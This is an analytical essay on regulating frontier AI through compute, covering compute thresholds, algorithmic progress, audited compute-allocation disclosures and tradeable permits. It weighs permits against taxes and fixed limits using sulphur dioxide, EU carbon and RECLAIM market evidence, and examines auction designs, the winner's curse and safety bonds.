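*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute attractive to regulators. It is detectable, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can withhold a chip, whereas anyone who has an algorithm can copy it. It is quantifiable, and its supply chain is highly concentrated, with a few companies dominating several key steps. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies have enough computing power for frontier work, so inspectors would have few firms to watch.

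Another advantage of capping compute is that a developer can estimate how much a training run will use before it starts, long before anyone can test the model. Evaluators can also test only for dangers they have thought of, whereas a cap on compute would restrain a model even if nobody had foreseen how it might do harm. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute limits to evaluations because no set of tests can cover every risk from an advanced system.

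The case against using compute to measure risk is that the two are only indirectly linked. More training compute predictably reduces a model's errors in predicting data. Fewer errors usually mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities can mean greater risk, but there are exceptions at each step. Sastry and colleagues warn that narrow systems, such as some military ones, could be dangerous even with little compute. A very large model may be harmless. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) objects that training compute doesn't measure how developers distribute a model or how widely people adopt it.

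Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. This extra training usually takes about 1% of the main run's compute, but Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements at this stage can have as much effect as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a finished model can become riskier without further training if its users let it use more compute on each answer.

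*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that researchers disagree about whether laws should use compute thresholds. Even defenders of thresholds mostly want to use them as a first filter, to identify models that regulators should examine more closely. This is the position of Heim and Koessler and of the California report. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too poor a proxy for risk to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. A permit scheme would use compute in this way, since a developer without enough permits could not train its model. If compute overstates a model's risk, the developer may have to abandon the model under a permit scheme, whereas under a filter it would have to pay for an unnecessary evaluation.

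### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

A fixed cap on compute loosens as algorithms improve. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for this progress. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a fixed cap allows 27 times as much effective compute after three years. To keep effective compute constant, the regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, leaving less than 4% of the original after three years.

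Nobody knows the true rate. The most detailed recent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then related each model's capability to its training compute:

C = k · log(F) + b

Here C is capability, F is the number of training operations, k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, which averaged 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation had its own training recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

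The range around this figure runs from no improvement to a factor of 50, mainly because k differs so much between the three generations. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, which were not always the most capable, and got a central estimate of 9. A 2024 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates the rate at 2 to 6.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Effective compute under a flat cap after three years |
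|---|---|---|
| 2024 study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 8 to 216 times |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 216 times (1 to 125,000) |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9 times (range 3 to 40) | 729 times (27 to 64,000) |

Because of this uncertainty, no fixed schedule for tightening the cap could reliably hold effective compute steady. If the regulator divided the cap by six each year and algorithms improved only twofold a year, effective compute would fall by two-thirds annually. If it halved the cap each year and algorithms improved sixfold, effective compute would triple annually.

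If a cap held developers to the training compute they use now, their models would probably still improve. Frontier models have improved by 0.55 units of capability a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year. On those central figures, freezing training compute would roughly halve the rate of progress.

A cap might also slow improvements in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much more efficient language models have become since the Transformer, the design most models use today, replaced the older LSTM. The gain was about 8-fold for very small models but about 3,360-fold at the scale of frontier models in 2023. Developers limited to small training runs might therefore miss much of the benefit of a new design. The paper attributes 72% of the larger gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to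 Transformers. If future gains also arrive in a few big jumps, a cap that seemed right one year could be far too loose the next.

Regulators could respond by reviewing the cap often. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests regular meetings of an expert panel. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would have the government measure frontier capabilities directly and use the results to adjust how companies must divide their compute. The measurements would include some private benchmarks, which are harder for developers to game. Either approach would require the evaluations that a simple cap was supposed to avoid.

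Efficiency gains also help developers that are too small to need permits. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, finds that as compute becomes cheaper and algorithms improve, more developers can reach any given level of performance, while the leaders move further ahead. A regulator could lower the permit threshold to cover the smaller developers, but would then have many more firms to supervise.

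Better algorithms can also pile up unused, which Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, calls a "software overhang". If a rule delays large training runs while research continues, developers could apply all the accumulated techniques at once when the regulator approves a run. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises a similar objection to the Plan A permit scheme, under which total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. The 100-fold increase would therefore make it about 25 times as fast if the agreement collapsed in 2033. That estimate is speculative, but the objection applies to any cap that might not last.

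### Checking what the compute is used for

Even within one company, the danger depends on how it uses its compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that initially spends 50% of its compute on making AI more capable, 5% on making it safer and 45% on serving customers. The scenario covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts, and it assumes a baseline 75% chance of catastrophe. If the lab keeps its total compute the same but moves some from customers to safety research, especially early on, the probability falls to 51%. With a baseline of 25%, it falls to 14%.

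These probabilities rest on judgments about risk that nobody can test, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Still, the model shows a real problem with unweighted permits, under which a lab would pay the same for compute whether it did safety research or trained a more dangerous model.

In Gan's model, slowing down makes AI safer only if safety researchers learn enough in the extra time. Each step up in capability carries the same danger at any speed, and slower research prolongs the lab's exposure to the models it already has. Research also slows by less than the cut in its compute. In the baseline, halving the share of compute that goes to capability research reduces its pace by only about 29%.

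To favour safer uses, a regulator would have to know how a lab divides its compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would need to confirm that the company uses the compute they can see as it claims, and that it has no other compute. Lifland argues that almost any rule to slow AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs both checks, since a company could otherwise break the rule on hardware that nobody monitors.

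Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company might report what it uses its compute for. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which chips it used and for how long. It would convert chip use into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 equivalents, and use both AI systems and human reviewers to classify each job. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as unrelated to capabilities. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research.

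Classification is the hardest step because safety research can also make models more capable. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that many cases are borderline. Even measuring total compute requires agreed rules, and Casper (2025) notes that regulators have yet to resolve several ambiguities about what to count. For example, the preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate artificial training data and to refine a finished model, while Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. In a permit market, the choice between these rules would change how much every developer pays.

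Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They claim that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even then. They designed the system they are assessing, and they say in the blog version of their proposal that they are not very confident in any one detail.

Whether 6% is good enough depends on the limit. The blog version suggests capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute and roughly estimates that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. If the 6% is a share of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the limit. Under Gan's baseline assumption, its research would be about 18% faster than the regulator believed, so most of the slowdown would remain. But in a permit market, a company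 could also sell every permit it saved by misreporting, so the incentive to cheat would be stronger than under a fixed limit.

Rival governments would trust each other's auditors even less. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes putting monitoring devices on the networks of existing data centres. Each side would rerun some of the declared work on computers it trusts and check that the results match. The system would also have to handle false alarms. If ten companies each filed 26 reports a year and 2% of honest reports looked suspicious, inspectors would face about five false alarms a year. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that deterrence weakens if cheats can pass off violations as malfunctions, but that an agreement will collapse if one side treats every malfunction as a violation. Both sides would need to agree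 in advance how to investigate alarms.

### Work that moves out of reach

Developers can move work to places that a cap does not cover, or divide it so that each part falls below a threshold. The effect of this leakage depends on where the work goes as well as how much of it moves. Suppose a cap removes 100 units of compute at home and 40 units reappear abroad. Total compute still falls by 60, but if the foreign developers do twice as much harm per unit, the leakage cancels 80% of the reduction in harm.

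American export controls show how hard it is to control who uses a chip. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models, came from remote access to data centres, many of them in other countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing power. ChinaTalk doubts whether the department will enforce it.

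Permits would also change what customers do. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users choose between AI services that a government can monitor and those it cannot. A policy that changes the relative cost of the two may steer users towards monitored services, have little effect, or drive them to unmonitored ones. Permits would raise costs for the developers they covered, and if those developers passed the cost on, some customers might switch to a model from outside the scheme.

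Foreign developers would not necessarily do all the work that a cap prevented, however, because they learn from the leading labs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American advances so closely. If a cap slowed the American labs, Chinese labs would have fewer new models and techniques to learn from. The article concludes that restricting American compute would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

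## Do permits work better than a tax or a fixed limit?

A tax on compute or a fixed limit for each developer would face the same measurement and leakage problems as a permit scheme. The choice among the three therefore depends on cost and on how badly each performs when the regulator's estimates are wrong. Pollution markets provide the longest record of permits in use.

### What pollution markets achieved

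The American market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, began in 1995 with the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units. In 2000 it expanded to about 3,200 units, with a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Power companies received permits free and could trade them or save them for later. Instruments measured emissions continuously, and companies paid a penalty of $2,000 for each ton they emitted without a permit. Compliance was nearly 100%, according to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012).

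Between 1990 and 2004 power plants' emissions fell by 36%, although they generated 25% more electricity from coal. A fixed limit for each plant could have produced the same total, so most of this is evidence for the cap and its enforcement rather than for trading. About a third of the early reductions came from cheaper rail freight rather than the cap. After the government stopped setting freight rates, around 1980, low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana became cheap enough to ship to power plants further east.

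Trading lowered costs by an estimated 15% to 90%, depending on which conventional rule and which years the comparison uses. Part of the saving came from letting companies choose their own method. Just over half of the units in the first phase relied mainly on cleaner coal, while only a tenth installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust. Requiring scrubbers everywhere might have ruled out cleaner coal, the cheaper option. Companies still must have missed some profitable trades, because the cost of cutting one more ton differed widely between plants in the first two years.

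No significant pollution hot spots appeared, although some people had feared that trading would create them. Still, later research cited by Schmalensee and Stavins suggests that exchange rates based on damage could have worked better than trading tons one for one. Christoph's risk weights follow the same logic.

The market eventually collapsed. New evidence showed that fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide seriously harmed people's health, which justified a much tighter cap. But Congress had written the cap into law and given the Environmental Protection Agency no power to change it. In 2005 the agency tried to tighten the limit through another part of the law, and the price of a permit passed $1,200 a ton. In 2008 a court struck down the new rule because it ignored which states the pollution ended up in, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The agency later replaced most of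 the trading with limits for each state, and by 2012 a permit sold for 56 cents. A cap on compute written into a statute would go out of date much sooner because algorithms improve so quickly.

Europe's early surplus of permits became clear in April 2006, when the first audited figures were published. The price fell from around €30 a tonne to close to zero by the end of 2007, because companies could not carry those permits into the next trading period. The recession that followed cut emissions, and by 2013 companies held about 2 billion spare permits, roughly a year's worth. Since 2019 the EU has managed the surplus with a reserve, which holds back permits from auction when too many are in circulation and releases some when there are too few. The price was below €10 for most of the period from 2012 to 2017 but briefly passed €100 in 2023.

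Studies that try to isolate the market's effect find a much smaller reduction than the 47% fall in emissions since 2005. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System Reduced CO2 Emissions Despite Low Prices*, estimated that the market prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total emissions. Colmer, Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, found that French manufacturers in the scheme cut their emissions by 14–16%, and found no sign that they had moved the work elsewhere. Both studies measure the scheme as a whole, so neither shows how much trading contributed.

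California's RECLAIM market, which began in 1994, covered nitrogen oxides from nearly 400 factories and power plants around Los Angeles. For the first few years the cap was higher than actual emissions, so permits were cheap and firms had little reason to buy pollution controls. The cap tightened each year, and firms could not save permits for later years. Then California's electricity crisis made old gas-fired plants run far more than usual. The average permit price rose from about $4,300 a ton in 1999 to about $45,000 in 2000. In 2001 the regulator took the large power plants out of the market, ordered them to install controls and charged them $15,000 for each ton above their allocation.

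Despite the crisis, RECLAIM seems to have reduced pollution. *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2012) compared plants in RECLAIM with similar Californian plants under conventional rules and found that emissions fell about 20% further under RECLAIM. The effect did not vary significantly with the income or ethnic make-up of the neighbourhood. This is the closest anyone has come, in any of the three markets, to directly testing trading against fixed rules, although the two groups may also have faced limits of different strictness.

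### When a price beats a quantity

The RECLAIM spike shows what a cap does when demand surges: the quantity stays put and the price jumps. Under a tax, the price stays put and firms pollute more. Martin Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which of these is the smaller mistake when a regulator has to act before it knows what cuts will cost. The advantage of a tax over a fixed total is

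Δ = s²(B'' + C'') / (2C''²)

Here s² is the variance of the unexpected part of marginal cost, the cost of cutting one more unit. C'' is the slope of marginal cost, which is positive because that cost rises as cuts get deeper. B'' is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative if the first cuts prevent the most harm. The tax is better if Δ is positive, which happens when marginal cost changes faster than marginal benefit.

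The two labs from the earlier example show why. With a cap of 100 units, the permit price is $30, and a tax of $30 would lead them to use the same 100 units. Suppose each unit turns out to be worth either $10 more or $10 less to both labs than expected, with equal chances. They still use 100 units under the cap, but under the tax they use 120 when demand is high and 80 when it is low.

If every unit does $30 of harm, the tax works better than the cap. When demand is high, the extra 20 units are worth an average of $35 each, and when demand is low, the 20 units that the labs give up are worth an average of only $25 each. Society gains $100 in both cases. But if the harm from one more unit is $30 at 100 units and rises by $1 with each unit, the extra 20 units do an average of $40 of harm each. The tax is then $100 worse than the cap, whether demand is high or low. The formula gives the same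 results when s² is 100, C'' is 0.5, and B'' is 0 for constant harm and −1 for rising harm.

Many economists prefer a tax on carbon because one year's emissions add little to the carbon dioxide already in the air, so the harm per tonne hardly changes within the year. Some AI harms may behave similarly. The next million AI-written scam messages, for example, probably do about as much damage as the last million. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof would use taxes for unemployment and other harms that grow smoothly, and caps for misaligned AI or catastrophic misuse, where a small increase in capability might be enough to cause a disaster. Regulators who wanted to prevent training runs above 10^27 operations would find it much easier to ban them than to guess what tax would stop them.

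A catastrophe threshold favours a cap over a tax only if the regulator knows roughly where the threshold is. Suppose a $3,000 catastrophe happens once total compute passes some threshold. If that threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150 units, each extra unit in that range adds a 1% chance of catastrophe, or $30 of expected harm. This is the flat case, in which the tax did better. If the threshold lies between 100 and 110 units, the tax causes a catastrophe whenever demand is high, while a cap of 100 always prevents it. Current knowledge about AI is closer to the wide range than the narrow one.

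But the case for a cap is stronger if profit and danger rise together. Weitzman's formula assumes that surprises in cost are unrelated to surprises in harm. In AI, a new algorithm could make each unit of compute both more valuable and more dangerous. Suppose that, in the flat case, harm per unit is $40 when demand is high and $20 when it is low. The tax's $100 advantage then becomes a $100 disadvantage, because under the tax labs use more compute just when each unit does the most harm.

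A regulator could roughly estimate s² and C'' from how developers' purchases respond to the price of compute. Nobody can yet estimate B'', which requires a curve relating compute to expected harm, or the correlation between surprises in value and surprises in danger. The benefits of cutting sulphur dioxide were also hard to predict. When Congress passed the law, some studies expected its benefits to about equal its costs. Schmalensee and Stavins report later estimates of $59–116 billion a year in benefits against $0.5–2 billion in costs, with more than 95% of the benefits coming from health effects that nobody had anticipated. How well a tax works also depends on what developers believe, and Gan cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk.

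### Price floors and ceilings

A permit scheme can borrow some features of a tax. The government can set a price floor by refusing to auction permits below a certain price, and a ceiling by selling as many extra permits as firms want at a higher price. California's carbon market has had a floor since its first auction in 2012, initially $10 a tonne, and a firm ceiling since 2021. A floor would have limited the price collapse in Europe, and a ceiling the price spike in Los Angeles.

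In the two-lab example, a floor of $25 and a ceiling of $35 would lead the labs to use 110 units when demand is high and 90 when it is low. The table compares the average result with that of a plain cap of 100 units.

| How expected harm grows | Tax of $30 a unit | Cap of 100 with a $25 floor and a $35 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| $30 for every unit | $100 better | $75 better |
| $30 for one more unit at 100 units, rising by $1 with each unit | $100 worse | $25 better |
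| $3,000 catastrophe at an unknown point between 100 and 110 units | $1,400 worse | $1,425 worse |

The mixture works well when harm rises gradually, because the labs can adjust a little but not too much. If harm rises sharply past a safe level, the mixture is as bad as the tax, because the government has promised to sell permits beyond that level. A regulator worried about catastrophe could set the ordinary cap at 95 and keep five permits in reserve to sell at $35. Total use could not exceed 100, but the price could still spike once the reserve ran out.

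felipecalerof proposes a different mixture. Each company would face a hard cap on its yearly compute for research and development, and a tax that rises as it approaches the cap. Small companies would pay nothing. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole yearly allowance into one giant model, and companies with an approved safety case (a documented argument that they can manage the risks) could earn a higher research cap. As AI becomes more profitable, companies will pay more tax in order to use more compute, so fewer unused advances pile up than under a fixed cap. But for the same reason the tax slows them less each year unless the regulator keeps raising it.

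### Taxing tokens

Some proposed taxes apply to the use of AI rather than its development. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count when billing for the use of their models. The tax would be a percentage of the bill and would go to the country where the customer uses the model, even if the model runs abroad. Irwin and colleagues want to protect public finances if AI displaces workers who pay income tax, and to give countries with few data centres a share of the proceeds.

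A company could under-report its tokens, so the cloud provider that runs the model would check the count from outside. If that failed, the provider would calculate the tax from average use, and as a last resort an auditor would get access to the model's internal workings. Rates would have to differ between families of models, because the number of tokens in a sentence can vary with the language and with the company's software.

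The tax is meant to address economic risks and would do little about catastrophic ones. It would not apply to training or to the models a company runs for its own research. A company would pay almost nothing on a dangerous model with few customers. felipecalerof makes a similar objection to any flat token tax, but concedes that lower revenue would leave companies less to invest in research.

Even as protection against job losses, the design has a gap. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers and exempt sales to businesses, so as not to discourage investment. But a company that replaces its call-centre staff with AI agents is a business customer, and would presumably pay no tax. The tax would also be proportional to price, so a 90% fall in the price of tokens would cut the tax on each one by 90%.

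felipecalerof would instead tax more capable systems at higher rates, on the assumption that they are likelier to replace workers than to assist them. That requires a reliable measure of capability. It also gives customers a reason to switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, and this limits how high the tax can go. Irwin and colleagues discuss a tax on operations as another alternative. They rate it as easy to audit but more likely to hold back innovation. Unlike a token tax, it could cover training, which makes it the closer substitute for compute permits.

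### Limits that nobody can trade

Other proposals don't use a price. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed requiring developers to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Developers would normally have to publish the safety work, so a company that disguised capability research as safety research would give its results to its competitors. IFP, a think tank, would encourage companies to move resources away from automated AI research only if that research crossed a risk threshold.

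Dean and Larsen would cap capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027, and they roughly estimate a delay of a year. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. In their example of a company without the cap, capability research takes 64% of compute, so the cap would divide it by 4.3. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, its research compute would return to the original amount after about twelve and a half months.

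Gan's model gives a somewhat shorter delay because research slows by less than its compute. Under its equations, the same cut stretches an 18-month takeoff to about 27 months. About six of the nine extra months come before AI reaches the capability level it would have reached halfway through the takeoff without the cut. The AI Futures Project likewise criticizes limits based on a constant share because they gain most of their time while AI is still relatively weak. Time gained later would be worth more, since the risks are higher then and more capable AI could help with safety research. One of its alternatives is to let companies automate their research only with models at least nine months old, which would slow progress less at first and more later.

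Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A. A limit on the growth of compute might have a more lasting effect than a limit on the share used for research. A 15% cap reduces research compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and its model implies that if compute grew half as fast, that length would also grow half as fast.

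The cap also gives companies a reason to buy chips they would not otherwise need, because each extra unit of research compute requires almost seven extra units of total compute. If the rule lapsed, a company could return to using 64% of its compute for research and more than quadruple its research compute overnight. Forethought's objection to Plan A about accumulated compute applies here as well.

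### What trading would add to such a limit

Companies could not trade shares directly, because one percentage point is 10 units for a company with 1,000 units of compute and 2 units for a company with 200. If the smaller company sold its points to the larger one, total research would grow. Before any trading, the regulator would have to convert the shares into amounts, here 150 units for the larger company and 30 for the smaller.

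Trading would then let a company that preferred to serve customers sell its research allowance, which might soften its opposition to the limit. The regulator could also see from the price how much the limit was costing. Schmalensee and Stavins note that the sulphur dioxide market let regulators see this cost continuously for the first time, but that the programme's design left them no way to respond. A sudden rise in the price of compute allowances might even be an early sign of a breakthrough, although prices in a market with so few traders would be hard to interpret.

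If permits can be traded, one lab could escape the slowdown by buying the others' permits. Suppose five labs of equal size each receive permits for 15% of their compute, and one lab buys them all. It can spend the equivalent of 75% of its own compute on capability research, more than the 64% it spent before. The industry as a whole would do far less of this research, but its leading lab would not have slowed down. Competitors might refuse to sell, but a lab that had fallen behind or run short of money would have a strong reason to sell.

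Concentration might also have a benefit. felipecalerof points out that caps on each company restrict only the leaders and let others catch up, which could leave more labs at the frontier. Trading could reduce that number. Whether one fast lab is safer than five slow ones depends on how much of the danger comes from racing and how much from the most capable model, which researchers have not settled.

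In the sulphur dioxide market, plants had to meet local air-quality limits no matter how many permits they bought. A compute regulator could similarly cap each lab's research compute, for example at 20% of its total compute, regardless of how many permits it bought. In the five-lab example, a buyer could then increase its research compute by at most a third. But the cap would leave little to trade. The sulphur dioxide market saved money because costs differed among thousands of generating units, and five labs that could each buy only a few extra permits would save much less.

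## What could auctions do, and who would win them?

A regulator could auction something scarce, such as compute permits or a fixed number of licences to train frontier models. Plan A, for example, would sell its permits for robots and chips to the highest bidder. A regulator could also turn approval into a contest in which companies compete on safety rather than price, and those that submit the safest models win a reward.

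### Selling a scarce right

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. A lab that values a licence at $80 million will bid less than that, because it would gain nothing by paying the full value. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only the second-highest bid, so the lab can bid the full $80 million. If its best rival bids $60 million, it pays $60 million. A lower bid would not reduce the price the lab pays if it wins, but it could lose the lab the licence, while a bid above $80 million could leave it paying more than the licence is worth to it.

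To sell many identical permits, a regulator would more likely use a uniform-price auction, as the EU's carbon market does. Bidders state how many permits they want at each price, and the regulator accepts the highest bids until the permits run out. Every winner then pays the price of the lowest accepted bid.

Sales of radio spectrum show what auctions can achieve. In the 1980s the United States gave away mobile-phone licences by lottery. One group of investors won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and sold it to a phone company for $41 million. In 1994 the government began auctioning spectrum, using a design that economists including Paul Milgrom had developed. The government sold many licences at once over several rounds, so companies could watch prices and assemble networks of neighbouring areas. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) quotes an estimate that spectrum sales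 worldwide have since been worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

New Zealand had a worse start. In 1990 it sold spectrum through second-price auctions with no minimum price, and some licences attracted hardly any serious bids. One company bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, while another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000.

Compute permits would be harder to auction, because half the permits for a training run may be worth nothing to a lab. If a lab needs 1,000 permits and bids for them separately, it might win only 600 and have to pay for them even though it can't use them. A combinatorial auction avoids this by letting the lab bid for all 1,000 or none. Milgrom's company Auctionomics and the exchange builder OneChronos have been developing such an auction for the commercial sale of computing time. Salmon describes how a buyer could ask for an uninterrupted block of hours, or accept more hours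 on older chips for slightly less money.

### Why the most optimistic lab tends to win

A lab that wins a training licence by underestimating the danger may harm everyone, whereas a phone company that overestimates the profit from a spectrum licence mostly harms its own shareholders. The discussion under *Secondary Risk Markets*, a 2023 blog post by Vaniver, includes an objection to auctioning permits for only three AI training runs a year: the auction would select by "who thinks they can make the most money from success?" rather than by who is least likely to fail.

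Suppose five equally safe labs expect the same profit from a licence, and the winner will have to pay for any harm it causes. The true expected harm is $10 billion. Each lab estimates it independently, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $3 billion. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of the five averages about $6.5 billion. The lab with that estimate subtracts the least from its expected profit, so it bids the most and wins.

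An auction can therefore sell a licence that nobody should have. If the licence would earn any lab $9 billion but cause $10 billion of harm, society loses $1 billion by issuing it. Adding bidders usually improves an auction, but here it makes this mistake more likely. A single lab has a 37% chance of underestimating the harm by enough to want the licence. With five labs, the chance that at least one does is 90%. With ten, the lowest estimate of the harm averages $5.4 billion.

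Careful bidders can correct for this effect, known as the winner's curse. Three petroleum engineers described it in 1971, after noticing that drilling rights tended to go to the companies that had most overestimated the oil. A lab in the example should reason that it will win only if its estimate is the lowest of the five, and add about $3.5 billion before it bids. One commenter on Vaniver's post expects professional insurers to make this correction routinely. AI labs may not, because the correction makes sense only to a lab that trusts its rivals' estimates as much as its own. It also fails if every lab has the same blind spot.

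If some labs really are safer than others, a low estimate of harm partly reflects real safety. Suppose the labs' true expected harm also has a standard deviation of $3 billion. On average, half of the winner's apparent safety advantage would then be real and half would be error. If the true differences had a standard deviation of only $1 billion, a tenth would be real.

### Bidders who cannot pay for the damage

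The example assumes that the winner can pay for all the harm it causes. Limited liability weakens the incentive to be careful, and in an auction it also affects who wins. Suppose two labs each expect to earn $12 billion from a licence, with a 10% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. One lab has $80 billion in assets, so its expected loss is $8 billion and it bids up to $4 billion. The other has $20 billion, so its expected loss is $2 billion and it bids up to $10 billion. The poorer lab wins, and if it pays $4 billion for the licence, it has only $16 billion left to compensate victims.

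The American government had a similar problem in 1996, when it let small companies pay for spectrum in instalments. A start-up called NextWave bid $4.7 billion for 63 licences and paid a tenth up front. Spectrum prices then fell, and NextWave filed for bankruptcy in 1998. Most of the spectrum lay idle while the company and the government fought in court. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not cancel the licences.

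Bidders offer more when they can pay in instalments, because they can default if the licence turns out to be worth too little. Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth either $10 billion or $2 billion, with equal probability. A bidder that has to pay immediately should offer no more than $6 billion. A bidder that pays a tenth now and can default on the rest can offer up to about $9.1 billion. A training licence gives a lab a similar option, because the lab gets the licence first and would pay for an accident only later, when it may not have the money.

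### Screening, bonds and safety scores

A regulator could test the labs first and let only those that meet a safety standard bid. Most of the protection would then come from the test. But if evaluators cannot tell a lab with $5 billion of expected harm from one with $15 billion, bidding will still favour whichever qualified lab is most optimistic.

Bonds deal with the problem of poor bidders. If both labs in the earlier example had to deposit $100 billion before training, each would risk the full damage and bid no more than $2 billion. The poorer lab would need outside backers, who would have reason to examine its safety because their own money would be at stake. But if tying up the money cost 2% a year more than the deposit earned, the bond would use up the whole $2 billion in one year. It is also hard to see who could post a bond for a catastrophe that did trillions of dollars of damage.

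A lab that underestimates the danger will be willing to post a bond, so Vaniver proposes adding a market in the risk. In the post's main example, Alice wants to borrow a $1,000 camera. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that she will break it, so he would put up the $1,000 in return for $51. Carol puts the chance at 9%, but ordinary insurance gives her no way to profit from Bob's mistake. Vaniver would make Bob post $2,000. The first $1,000 would compensate the camera's owner if Alice broke it, and the other $1,000 would back bets that she will break it, which Carol could buy. Their betting would bring the price to about 7%, and Alice would pay about $70. If borrowing the camera is worth only $60 to her, she won't borrow it.

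Vaniver calls the idea half-baked, and commenters on the post identify several gaps. Bob could buy all the bets himself, which would recreate the ordinary insurance market. Carol would profit if Alice broke the camera, which gives her a reason to cause the accident. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect on a bet.

In a scoring auction, the regulator ranks bids on safety as well as price. Suppose it subtracts its estimate of each lab's harm from the lab's offer. A lab that offers $14 billion and has $12 billion of estimated harm scores $2 billion. It loses to a lab that offers $11 billion and has $7 billion of estimated harm, which scores $4 billion. If every score is negative, the regulator issues no licence.

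California's transport department has used a similar rule for roadworks, scoring contractors on their price and how many days they promise to take. In a 2011 study, the economists Gregory Lewis and Patrick Bajari found that contractors finished these jobs 30–40% faster than similar jobs under ordinary contracts. Harm from a future AI model is harder to score than days of roadwork, because a regulator can only estimate it. If the regulator's estimates had the same $3 billion errors as the labs' own, the auction would tend to choose the lab whose danger the regulator had most underestimated.

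### A handful of buyers

In 1984 the economist Robert Hahn analysed a permit market in which one large firm can influence the price and the others take it as given. He found that permits reach the firms that value them most only if the large firm starts with exactly as many as it will end up using. If it starts with more, it sells too few, which keeps the price high, and if it starts with fewer, it buys too few, which keeps the price low.

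In the earlier trading example, Labs A and B both took the price as given, and A ended up with 70 of the 100 units whatever the initial split. If A can influence the price, the result depends on how the regulator divides the permits.

| Permits A starts with | Permits B starts with | A's units after trading | B's units after trading | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 46.7 | 53.3 | $6.67 |
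| 50 | 50 | 63.3 | 36.7 | $23.33 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 | $30 |
| 100 | 0 | 80 | 20 | $40 |

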